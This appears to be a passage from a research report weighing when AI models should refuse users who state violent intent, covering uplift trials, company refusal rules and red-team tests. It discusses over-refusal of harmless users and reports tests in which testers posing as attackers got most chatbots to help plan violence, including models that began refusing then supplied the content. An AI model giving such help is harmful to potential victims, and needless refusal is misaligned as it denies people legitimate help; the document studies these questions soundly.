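*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's model to weigh similar factors, including the probability of harm, its severity and how much difference the model's help would make. It also suggests imagining 1,000 users sending the same message, which is one way to picture p.

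In this rule, p is not the chance that the user will attack someone. Many people who mean harm when they type a message never act on it, and a low u accounts for that.

### Three requests

Suppose B is 1, representing an hour of a harmless person's time. A murder that shortens the victim's life by 40 years takes away about 350,000 hours, so H would be at least 350,000. Suppose also that a user's statement raises p from 0.01% to 0.2%. These numbers are all illustrative.

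| Request | uH | Refuse if p is above | Without the statement (p = 0.01%) | With the statement (p = 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely known information | 10 | About 9% | Answer | Answer |
| Moderately useful answer | 1,000 | About 0.1% | Answer | Refuse |
| Help towards mass casualties | 10,000,000 | About 1 in 10 million | Refuse | Refuse |

A user's stated intent to cause harm changes the decision only for requests of intermediate risk. Widely known information adds so little to a user's ability to cause harm that the assistant should provide it even to a group in which one user in 20 means harm. The assistant should refuse help that could contribute to mass casualties even when the user has said nothing alarming, because the danger is so great.

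In odds form, the rule is that the assistant should refuse when the odds that the user means harm exceed B divided by uH. A statement of harmful intent multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is about 20 in this example, so it changes the decision only in the middle range, where uH is between about 500 and 10,000. For a weaker signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, like that of the violence instruments Fazel and colleagues reviewed, the range would shrink to between about 7,100 and 10,000.

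Using the same p for all three requests is a simplification, because far fewer people want to kill thousands than want to hurt one person. If only one in 100 million people asking for the most dangerous help meant harm, the assistant would answer under the rule, and would refuse if a statement multiplied the odds by 20. But a company would need to be very confident in such a low estimate before relying on it, since a single mistake could kill thousands of people.

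The result also depends heavily on u. The next table keeps H at 350,000 and changes only the uplift.

| Uplift (u) | uH | Refuse if p is above | Effect of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 105 | 0.94% | None, because the assistant answers either way |
| 0.3% | 1,050 | 0.095% | The assistant refuses instead of answering |
| 3% | 10,500 | 0.0095% | None, because the assistant refuses either way |

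An uplift of 0.3% means that giving the answer to 330 people who intend harm leads to about one extra murder. If the true figure is ten times higher or lower, the user's statement makes no difference to the decision. Estimates of the uplift from a single chatbot answer are unlikely to be accurate to within a factor of ten.

The rule also depends on the moral assumption that small benefits to many people can outweigh a serious harm to one. Someone who thinks no number of saved hours could justify a death would refuse far more often. But applied strictly, that view would require refusing nearly everything, because almost any useful answer could help some attacker a little.

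### How researchers estimate uplift

Measuring u directly would mean giving an AI model to half of a group of would-be attackers and counting the attacks by each half. Researchers instead recruit harmless volunteers and compare how well they perform a task an attacker might need to do, with and without the model. The group without the model can normally use the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use the leading models of mid-2025 without the software that normally blocks dangerous requests, while the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five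 without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with model access to succeed. So few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

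The rule requires an added chance of harm, but the pooled estimate for the core tasks as a whole was a ratio of about 1.3. Applied to the 6.6% who succeeded without a model, that ratio would add about two percentage points, with a plausible range from a two-point decrease to a nine-point increase. Even an exact figure would not be u, because the volunteers were given a laboratory and supplies. A real attacker would have to obtain those, avoid the police and carry out the attack, and could fail at any stage.

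A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, suggests that the trial's result is already out of date. It used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one of the tasks, and found that only 29 people with access to the models had used both the right materials and the right method. Twelve had succeeded, so if nobody outside the 29 had a chance of succeeding, the success rate for the manual work was as high as 41%. The earlier count implied 21%, because 56 people appeared to have chosen the right materials, and this made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. Part of the problem was bad advice from the models, and the paper also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes.

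Computer-based tasks have shown much greater uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. Answering questions correctly is only part of carrying out an attack, but it is the part a chatbot can help with most directly.

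Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran the newest of these trials, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They recruited 527 non-experts to write attack plans while playing fictional attackers who wanted to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Some had only the internet, and some used an unreleased Amazon model from the start. Others wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help on a second day. Experts rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

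The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model raised a rating by at least a tenth of the scale and by more than chance would explain. The increase had to meet both conditions for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filter, and in follow-up tests the model no longer exceeded the limits.

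That standard could miss important uplift. The study would not count a five-percentage-point increase in the estimated chance of mass casualties as material. Under the decision rule, that increase would be enormous, since for 1,000 deaths it would make uH about 17.5 million. The ratings are also only experts' guesses, because nobody carried out the plans. In at least one of the four areas, the model had opposite effects on new and revised plans, so an attacker's uplift may depend on how much planning they have already done.

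Experts also disagree about what success in a laboratory would mean for the risk of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak give a reason for more concern in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest way to misuse biology requires only basic laboratory skills.

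This uncertainty matters less for the most dangerous requests than for those with moderately useful answers, where a much smaller error could reverse the decision. In the mass-casualty example, even if u were a hundred times lower, the assistant should still refuse whenever p was above 0.001%, so it would refuse with or without the statement.

### Uplift for ordinary violence

Stabbing a housemate requires none of the skills that these trials measured. A chatbot could still raise the chance of an attack by helping with the plan, encouraging the attacker or keeping him going when he might have given up.

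Help with planning probably adds less for attackers who already know the place, as most of the shooters in the FBI's study did. A model could still help by putting the steps in order or pointing out a mistake. Experts could rate plans for ordinary attacks as they did in the Amazon study, though they would again be guessing what would work.

Encouragement can add risk even when it includes no dangerous information. Suppose a fired worker has a 1% chance of attacking his former manager, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing that the manager deserves it raises the chance to 1.3%. The uplift is 0.3 percentage points, the same as in the middle row of the table on uplift, although the chatbot has told him nothing about weapons or where the manager lives. Ringrose described this kind of effect as "facilitated fixation". A chatbot could have this effect even if it refused every request for practical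 help.

A conversation could also lower the worker's chance of attacking, say from 1% to 0.7%. Its uplift would then be negative, and talking to him would be better than refusing even if he certainly meant harm. An assistant should therefore estimate uplift for the particular reply it might give, because a reply that withholds practical help and challenges the plan has a different uplift from one that provides the help.

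The biology trial gives some indirect evidence about persistence. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models than of the internet group reached the step. Someone who would otherwise give up at the first difficulty might continue if a chatbot solved each problem as it came up. But the volunteers were paid and had no reason to feel guilty or afraid. A would-be attacker may stop for reasons other than difficulty, and a chatbot that solves practical problems would not necessarily remove those reasons.

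Researchers could safely study a mild form of encouragement by having people discuss an ordinary grievance with a chatbot. They would randomly assign each person to a version that agrees with them or one that questions them, then measure how angry they are and whether they want revenge. This would show whether the effect is large enough to worry about, though not how many more people would commit murder.

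### If the information is available anyway

A common argument for answering is that the user could find the same information elsewhere, so a refusal only wastes a harmless person's time. In the rule, this means u is close to zero, which is nearly right for knife sharpening.

For harder problems, the uplift trials test the argument directly, because their comparison groups had internet access. In the study that Zhang reports, novices who could search online but had no model did far worse than those with one. Public information can be scattered, technical or mixed with mistakes, and a model may save the user from having to find, understand and check it.

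The argument also assumes that someone who meets an obstacle will go round it, but research on suicide prevention shows that people often don't. Too, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, combined studies of places where many people had killed themselves, mostly bridges. Restricting access, usually with a physical barrier, reduced suicides at those places by 91%. Suicides at nearby places of the same type showed no clear change, and suicides by the same method fell by 23% overall.

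An earlier, less encouraging analysis found 44% more suicides at nearby sites. According to *Effectiveness of physical barriers to prevent suicide by jumping from high-risk bridges*, that figure was very uncertain because most of the studies behind it covered few deaths. In one of the larger studies, suicides at nearby bridges were up 63% at first but down 20% over the longer term.

Some people may still have gone elsewhere. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* found that suicides at one Australian bridge fell from 95 in the nine years before a barrier to none afterwards. Jumping suicides away from bridges rose from 93 to 143, but the overall rate of suicide by jumping fell.

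The evidence that barriers reduce suicide overall is weaker. Too and colleagues found no clear change in suicides by all methods combined. But such places account for only about 1% of suicides in Australia, so preventing every suicide there would lower the total by about 1%, which is far too little to detect in these studies.

A refusal is also a much weaker obstacle than a barrier. It may be closer to a limit on how many painkillers a shop can sell in one pack, since a refused user can open a search engine just as a determined buyer can go to another shop. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 earlier reviews and found that limits on packs of paracetamol reduced hospital admissions for self-poisoning but had mixed effects on deaths. It rated the quality of 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low. Small obstacles can still work in some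 settings. *The “Suicide Guard Rail”* reports that a minimal change to a Swiss hospital's windows reduced jumps.

Obstacles can prevent suicide partly because the intention may pass. Most people who survive a jump do not later die by suicide. Planned violence may be different, because attackers often have more time to get around an obstacle. A refusal that delays someone by two minutes seems unlikely to change much if they have been planning for a week or more, as many of the shooters in the FBI's study had.

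Someone in a rage may be more like a person in a suicidal crisis, since the anger could pass within an hour. But an angry person rarely needs information to hurt someone. The people a short delay is most likely to stop often don't need the chatbot's help, and people who do need it often have time to look elsewhere.

The evidence from suicide research seems most relevant when a refusal leaves an attacker with a hard problem to solve. A would-be poisoner who cannot identify a suitable substance might give up, make a mistake or ask somebody who becomes suspicious. None of these outcomes is certain, but a refusal can be worthwhile without stopping everyone.

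Suppose 2% of people who mean harm and get an answer go on to kill someone. If refusing would make one in 20 of those killers give up, u is 0.1%, and with H at 350,000 the assistant should refuse when p is above about 0.28%. If refusing would stop one in five, u is 0.4% and the threshold falls to about 0.07%. If p is 0.2%, the assistant should answer in the first case and refuse in the second, although in both cases most of the killers would still kill someone.

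Unlike refusals, bridge barriers also place almost no burden on other people. Pedestrians can still cross, but a novelist whom an assistant refuses doesn't get the answer. Evidence that an obstacle saves lives is therefore not enough to justify a refusal without some estimate of B.

### What the rule leaves out

A statement of intent can lower B as well as change p. Someone who writes "I want to stab my housemate" to see how the software reacts may not care about sharpening a knife. If the average benefit to harmless users who send that message is only 0.01, the refusal threshold for widely known information with a uH of 10 falls from about 9% to 0.1%. A statement that raises p to 0.2% would then justify refusing even the knife advice.

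That doesn't hold for every violent message. A novelist who writes that a character wants to poison her husband may value the answer as much as anyone. Other users may make a dark joke while asking for something they need. The assistant has to consider which harmless people would send the message and what they would lose if it refused.

The rule also considers one answer at a time, while an attacker may ask for a plan in pieces. This matters when the pieces are much more dangerous together. If the risks of ten answers only added up, the benefits would add up too, and the threshold would stay the same. But suppose each of ten answers has a uH of 10 by itself, and together they complete a plan with a uH of 10,000. Each answer has a threshold of about 9% when judged separately, but the full set, with a total benefit of 10, has a threshold of about 0.1%. An assistant that judged every request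 separately would answer all ten for a user with a p of 0.2%, when it should have stopped before completing the plan.

Users can also adapt by not stating their intent. A likelihood ratio of 20 could mean that 20% of users who mean harm say so, compared with 1% of harmless users. If an assistant refused the middle request only when users stated harmful intent, the refusals would then affect just one in five users who mean harm. The rest would say nothing and get the answer.

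People who mean harm are less likely to say so once they know the rule, as with police referrals. Suppose the share of them who say so falls from 20% to 4%, while the share of harmless people who make such a statement stays at 1%. The likelihood ratio falls to 4, and a statement raises p only to about 0.04%. That is below the 0.1% threshold for the moderately useful answer, so the statement would no longer justify refusing it. Users who say nothing about intent would be almost as likely to mean harm as the average user, so only the danger of the answer itself could justify refusing them.

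## What rules have AI companies set for stated intent, and do their reasons hold?

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to refuse some questions because of the reason the user gives, even though the models would answer the same questions without it. The rule of weighing expected harm against benefit gives little support for this when the information is widely known, because a violent statement seldom makes harm likely enough to justify refusing. Either the companies' rules are too strict, or they are based on something other than the chance of an attack.

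### The knife and the bomb

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (Askell et al.) says Claude should answer a user who asks how to whittle a knife. If the user adds "so that I can kill my sister", Claude should withhold the instructions, but it can discuss the wish to kill her. Claude may also stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user claims to have been joking or asks for something else.

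Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose its reply as a policy for all of them. One of their examples is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. Most of the 1,000 would be curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can probably explain what to keep apart and why. It should be more hesitant if the user asks for detailed instructions for making such gases at home. Neither user states a purpose, but the wording of the second request makes an innocent one less plausible. Askell and colleagues also give a reason unrelated to risk, which is that handing over the instructions without hesitation would be out of character for Claude even if the user could find them elsewhere.

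The exercise can also favour answering a request even if most of its senders mean harm, when the possible harm is small or the other users benefit a lot. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use them to hurt others. Explaining how to whittle a knife seems low-risk, but Claude should still refuse a user who says he wants the knife to kill his sister.

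The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, has a firmer rule. A model should refuse to help once a user indicates illicit intent, even if it would have given the same information in a different context. Neither users nor the developers who build products on the model can switch this rule off.

OpenAI illustrates its rule on stated intent with two questions about a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. If a user simply asks for the bomb's volume, the model should answer, since mentioning a bomb is no reason to refuse. If a user wants help building the bomb and asks for the volume in order to buy enough explosive, the model should refuse. The formula is in school textbooks, so withholding it hardly hinders anyone. OpenAI also counts it as a violation if the model declines to help with the bomb but then gives the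 volume of an ordinary sphere of the same size.

When a user writes "I want to shoot someone" without asking for anything, OpenAI prefers a sympathetic reply that suggests talking to a trusted person or a professional. It treats a bare refusal as a minor fault, and a reply that asks whether the user has a gun or wants advice on getting one as a serious fault. A threat assessor would also want to know whether the user has a gun, but to help prevent a shooting. OpenAI's example doesn't make clear whether a model may ask about a gun in order to suggest that someone else look after it.

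OpenAI tells its models to normally assume good intentions and help when the user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer. The models should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. This ban makes some sense, because a person planning an attack can give whatever answer will get them help, while a harmless person may feel accused. Askell and colleagues set no such ban in their discussion of intentions, although they too note that Claude usually cannot verify what people tell it.

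The rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' current behaviour. OpenAI has also revised the Spec since October 2025. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describes a December revision that added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

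Other companies have published shorter rules. In 2025, xAI released safety instructions telling its Grok 4 model not to assist users who were clearly trying to commit crimes. Under Google's guidelines for its Gemini app, replies should not encourage or enable dangerous activities. Under Meta's licence for its Llama models, users agree not to use the models to plan or promote violence. Of these three, only xAI's instruction makes the model's answer depend on the user's purpose, and it leaves the model to decide what counts as "clearly".

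### What OpenAI changed in 2026

A user can easily evade a rule about stated intent by opening a new chat if the model can't access the earlier statement there. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a measure the company announced in May to address this. A separate model, trained to reason about safety, writes *safety summaries*, short factual notes about worrying things a user said earlier. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations.

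Suppose the fired warehouse worker writes on Monday that he wants his former manager dead. On Thursday, in a new chat, he asks when the day shift at a particular warehouse ends. The question looks ordinary by itself, but with a summary of Monday's chat, ChatGPT could decline to answer and return to the subject of the manager.

OpenAI limits the summaries to suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It keeps them for a limited time, uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and does not treat them as part of ChatGPT's general memory of the user. Mental health professionals, including specialists in forensic psychology, advised on when to create a summary and how long the model should consider it. The announcement gives no retention period and describes no way for users to read or correct a summary. That could matter to a novelist if a summary recorded her character's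 plan as her own.

OpenAI announced further limits on October 30, 2026, and said they would start to take effect within weeks. According to Bot Mutiny, when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI did not define the warning signs. The same announcement included the plan to end chats that fixate on violence.

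Two of the October limits apply whatever the user intends. Under the first, according to Constantin, ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attacker used and how the attacker got them, or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did. It will withhold these details even if they are available elsewhere online, and "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, or how to spot warning signs. Under the second, ChatGPT won't give teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when the question looks harmless.

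| Rule | What triggers it | Does the user's intent matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: whittling a knife | A stated wish to kill | Yes |
| OpenAI: volume of a bomb | A stated plan to build it | Yes |
| OpenAI: safety summaries | Signs of harmful intent in earlier chats | Yes, though the model may have to infer it |
| OpenAI: more conservative answers | Warning signs in recent chats | Yes, though the model may have to infer it |
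| OpenAI: ending chats | Signs of fixation on violence | Partly, since a fixated user may have no plan |
| OpenAI: past mass attacks | The subject | No |
| OpenAI: weapons information for teenagers | The user's age and the subject | No |
| Both: serious help with mass-casualty weapons | The danger of the answer | No |

The limit on past attacks is easier to defend as a rule for everyone than as a rule about stated intent. Identifying with earlier killers was one of the signs that best separated the German school shooters from other students, but a person who studies such killers in order to imitate them doesn't have to say so. Applying the limit to everyone does mean that a journalist checking how a gunman got his rifle will have to look elsewhere, and so will a 16-year-old who hunts with her father and has a practical question about their equipment.

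### Does a stated purpose predict harm?

A person who states a harmful purpose is probably more likely to act on it than one who doesn't, but this is a weak reason to refuse. In the illustrative figures used to test the decision rule, a statement raised the chance that a user meant harm from 0.01% to 0.2%, but refusing widely known information was justified only at a chance of about 9%. Refusing whittling instructions would be even harder to justify this way, because nearly anyone who wants to stab a relative already has a better knife.

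The case for refusing is stronger if the harmless people who send the message have little interest in the answer. Most people who write that they want to whittle a knife to kill their sister are presumably joking, angry or testing the software, and few of them want to learn to whittle. Even a small chance of harm can then justify refusing, mainly because almost nobody loses anything from the refusal.

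A simple rule also avoids relying on separate estimates of uplift, which are rough and which a model has to make in seconds. OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, and argues that specific rules make its behaviour more predictable. Refusing whenever the user states a harmful purpose will often be unnecessary for trivial questions, where mistakes do little harm, but it will more often be right for moderately useful answers, where a model that underestimated the danger could help to kill someone.

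A better reason to stay wary after a user claims to have been joking is that the claim is a weak predictor of harmless intent. Suppose that, when challenged, 90% of harmless users and 60% of users who mean harm say they were joking. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 90%, or about 0.67, so the claim lowers the chance that the user means harm from 0.2% to about 0.13%, which is still 13 times the starting figure of 0.01%. These percentages are invented, but the claim could be strong evidence only if people who meant harm were reluctant to make it. They have little reason to be, because it is easy to lie about having joked.

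An assistant can stay wary without refusing everything that follows. The earlier remark is irrelevant if the user next asks for a pasta recipe, but it matters a great deal if he asks how to find out where his sister now lives. The same reasoning supports safety summaries, which are useful for questions that are dangerous to answer only because of an earlier statement.

Prediction cannot explain OpenAI's rule about the bomb, though. Knowing the volume of a sphere adds practically nothing to a bomber's chance of success, so answering would do little expected harm even if the user were very likely to be serious.

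### Is it wrong to help once the purpose is known?

OpenAI argues in its Model Spec that helping a user who has indicated illicit intent would be "an implicit endorsement of the illicit behavior". This reason does not depend on predicting what the user will do.

Taken literally, this reason is weak. A model could supply the volume and condemn the bomb in the same reply, and no reader would think the reply endorsed bombing. Yet OpenAI rejects a reply much like that. It seems to object to the help itself, and that is a fair objection, because condemning the bomb doesn't make the volume less useful for building it.

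The better version of the argument is about *complicity*, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that somebody else commits. It also fits another of OpenAI's examples, in which a model should not give tips on getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a shop owner to get the same list. OpenAI admits that this is not ideal, but regards the thief's deception as misuse by a person, not misbehaviour by the model. Askell and colleagues likewise think that a user who gives false context to obtain help takes on part of the responsibility for any harm. That shift in responsibility is central to an argument about complicity, even though it makes no difference to the victim.

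Criminal courts have long dealt with sellers who knew what a buyer intended. In *Backun v. United States* (1940), an American appeals court said that someone who sold a gun knowing the buyer meant to commit murder could hardly escape conviction by showing that he had charged full price. In *National Coal Board v Gamble*, an English case of the 1950s, a judge similarly reasoned that a seller could be guilty of helping a murderer even if he cared only about his profit.

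Some American law requires more than knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, a model statute from 1962 that influenced many states, a helper is an accomplice only if his purpose is to promote or facilitate the crime. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a California appeals court refused to revive a conspiracy charge against a man who knew that some customers of his telephone answering service were prostitutes but had no special stake in their business. The court added that knowledge alone might be enough if the crime were much more serious, such as extorting a ransom. New York has a separate, lesser offence for people who believe they are probably helping someone who intends a crime, if the help does contribute to a felony.

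Courts have been less demanding about how much difference the help must make. In 1894, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled on the case of a judge named Tally, who had tried to stop a telegram from warning a man that Tally's brothers-in-law were coming to kill him. It held that Tally could be an accomplice even if the man would have died anyway. By the same reasoning, a shopkeeper who believed a customer's threat could not excuse selling the customer a knife by pointing out that the shop next door also sold them.

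These cases concern people who knew or believed that a crime was coming, and an assistant usually has no good reason to believe that. If two in 1,000 people who send a violent message mean it, the assistant has no grounds to think that this user probably does, and the New York offence requires at least that belief. In the other 998 cases there is no crime for anyone to be complicit in. If a customer says he's buying a spade to bury his wife, a shopkeeper who takes this as a joke and sells it to him has done nothing wrong, provided he had no reason to take the man seriously.

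An AI company also differs from a shopkeeper because normally no employee has read the message when the model replies. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a civil claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to keep the group off services that were open to everyone. That ruling may help a chatbot's maker less, because the chatbot writes a new reply to one person's stated plan. Once a human reviewer has read the conversation, the company can no longer claim ignorance if it lets the model go on helping.

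Moral responsibility may reach further than criminal liability, and philosophers disagree about whether a helper who makes no difference shares the blame. Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that such a helper can share it. Thousands of airmen took part in the 1945 bombing of Dresden, and hardly any of them individually changed the outcome, but Kutz holds each accountable for intentionally joining in what the group did. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), think that knowingly contributing can be enough for blame, even if the helper doesn't share the wrongdoer's aim. They think the degree of blame depends partly on how bad the wrong is and how much the helper contributes.

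Neither theory gives strong grounds for condemning an assistant that tells someone the volume of a sphere. Unlike the airmen, the assistant has not joined a bombing campaign, and it contributes almost nothing. Both theories give much stronger grounds for refusing when there is good reason to believe the person's stated intent and the answer would really help them.

A defender of the companies' rules could instead cite Bernard Williams's 1973 example of George, an unemployed chemist who can take a job developing chemical weapons, which he opposes. If he turns it down, a keener chemist will take it, and the research will go faster. Williams thought George could still be right to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Anthropic has a similar worry about Claude handing over instructions that are available elsewhere. If George may refuse when refusing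 makes things slightly worse, an assistant can surely refuse when refusing makes no difference.

George, however, knows what the laboratory is for, whereas the assistant serves many users, nearly all of whom have no plan to harm anyone. "Helping a murderer" poorly describes what it does for them. Complicity is a reason to refuse in addition to the expected harm, so the assistant should refuse at a lower probability of harm than it otherwise would. But that threshold can't be close to zero, or the assistant would have to treat every tasteless joke as a sincere statement of intent.

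### Does refusing teach people to hide their reasons?

The user who wanted to whittle a knife to kill his sister can get instructions by deleting the seven words that state his purpose. If refusals depend on what people admit, users who mean harm have a reason to hide it, and the assistant loses one of its few signs of intent. The people it refuses will increasingly be those who didn't care about getting an answer.

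OpenAI accounts for this kind of gaming elsewhere in the Model Spec. A model may not write political persuasion tailored to one person, even if a user describes himself and asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI points out that otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI evidently expects some users to lie to get what they want, and it is easier for them to leave out a purpose than to invent one.

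Self-interest is a reason to trust an admission of harmful intent only if the speaker stands to lose something he wants by making it. Courts use a similar idea when they admit hearsay evidence of statements that damaged the speaker's own interests. A joker who doesn't want whittling instructions loses nothing when Claude refuses to give them. Someone who does want them, and knows that Claude refuses after such an admission, has the most reason to keep quiet about his intent.

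Some evidence from psychotherapy suggests that penalising candour can backfire. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients had raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have avoided asking about violence. States differ in many ways that such a comparison can miss, so the estimate is far from certain. The laws are also an imperfect parallel to chatbot refusals, because a therapist's warning can bring the police to a patient's door, while a refusal only denies the user one answer.

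That difference is a good reply to the objection. Fear of a ban or an arrest is probably the main thing that keeps people from speaking candidly, and it has grown since newspapers reported the felony charge against the Florida woman who used Claude like a diary. People who voiced violent plans would have the same reason to fear a referral even if an assistant answered all their trivial questions, so dropping the refusals would do little to keep them talking.

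Many people also don't act strategically. Two-thirds of the would-be and actual assassins in the Secret Service's study had said or written something that pointed to an attack, even though it could have exposed them. The Florida man who threatened his former girlfriend described his plan to ChatGPT for about two months. Somebody who is furious or obsessed may not consider how the software will respond, so even a rule that catches only careless people will include some who are dangerous.

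Safety summaries can carry a user's stated purpose from one conversation into others, so someone who deletes the seven words and tries again in a new chat may find that ChatGPT is still cautious. This closes a loophole, but it also discourages candour. A person who knows about the summaries may use a different account or another company's chatbot. Harmless users may become guarded too. A crime novelist who stops explaining that she is writing fiction will get worse help, and a mother with unwanted thoughts of hurting her baby, who already tends to hide them, would have one more reason to do so.

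If a rule ignores intent, so that ChatGPT gives everyone the same limited answer about a past massacre, nobody gains by concealing their reason for asking. But every harmless user gets the limited answer too, so such a rule would work badly for knife sharpening, where a full answer helps many cooks and hardly ever an attacker.

### Is refusing trivial information only symbolic?

A critic could accept everything above and still object that refusing to give a bomber the volume of a sphere leaves the bomber as capable as before. On this view, the refusal benefits only the company, by protecting its reputation or keeping its model from being complicit.

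One counterargument is that an answer can affect a user without teaching him anything. If a man writes that he wants to stab his housemate and the assistant cheerfully explains how to sharpen a knife, it treats the stabbing as an ordinary task. Threat assessors already worry about chatbots that validate a vulnerable person's grievance. A refusal that takes the statement seriously might interrupt that validation, though nobody has measured how often it does. This is a reason to avoid a cheerful answer, but it doesn't show that withholding the information works better than giving it while seriously challenging the plan.

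Another argument for refusing concerns training. Askell and colleagues believe that teaching Claude even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. If so, a model that learned to help people who say they intend to kill with trivial tasks might become more willing to help them with serious ones. But the same belief can also count against refusing. Askell and colleagues warn that a model taught to recommend professional help whenever emotions come up, even when this doesn't serve the person, could learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A model taught to withhold harmless facts for the sake of appearances might learn the same thing.

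These reasons are modest, but there are hardly any opposing reasons in the cases the companies chose. Few people who ask for help building a bomb have an innocent need for the volume, and those who do can work it out in a minute. A symbolic reason can reasonably be enough when the practical stakes are this small.

A stated intent to harm should not by itself make an assistant refuse when the answer could protect somebody. Suppose a woman writes that she will stab her violent husband if he comes home drunk again, and then asks how to stop a deep wound from bleeding. Her statement makes the question more urgent, and explaining first aid would not help her stab him. The assistant should tell her how to stop the bleeding, urge her to call an ambulance if anyone is hurt, and help her find a safe way out of the house before he returns.

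## How well do models tell dangerous users from harmless ones in tests?

Tests can show how often a model follows its company's rules for treating users who voice harmful intent. A model can make a mistake by helping someone who seems to be planning violence, or by refusing someone who isn't. Testers often measured only one of these mistakes, but a low rate of one means little without the rate of the other. For example, a chatbot that refused every request would never help an attacker, but it would be useless to everyone else.

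### Testers posing as attackers

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the testers set up accounts as 13-year-old boys and used 18 scenarios that resembled real school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings. Their messages contained clues to a motive, such as racist remarks.

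Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and Claude discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases.

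Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports a total of 720 responses and describes the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. If the responses were split equally, there would be 72 per chatbot, and Claude's 76% could vary by about ten percentage points either way by chance. The gap between Perplexity and Claude is much too large to be due to chance.

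CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, wrote that the requests called for "an immediate and total refusal", which is clearly right for tactical advice to someone who seems to be planning a massacre. But some of the answers that Security Management describes contained information anyone could look up, while others could have made an attack deadlier, and both kinds count equally in a single percentage. The reported results also include no harmless users with similar questions, so we can't tell from them whether Claude recognised danger better or just refused more often.

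A larger test produced similar results. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), a press release from the London-based nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, describes almost 2,500 single questions, based on how terrorists really use AI, that the group put to 27 models. The models fully refused 57% of the time. About a third of their responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

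In 15% of responses, the model began by refusing but then supplied the content. The models had apparently detected the danger in these cases, so better detection would not have prevented the mistake.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting a gun. A knife attack takes little technical knowledge, so differences in uplift might justify more caution about bombs than about knives, but they can't justify less caution about chemical weapons than about bombs.

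In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported on a follow-up with more than 130 models, in which some prompts openly declared an intent to cause mass harm. Three in five models failed. One complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough to fail a model. That is a reasonable standard for help with mass killing, but the share of models that failed doesn't show how often a typical model helps. A model that gave such an answer to only one in 200 of these requests would have about a 63% chance of failing a test that contained 200 of them.

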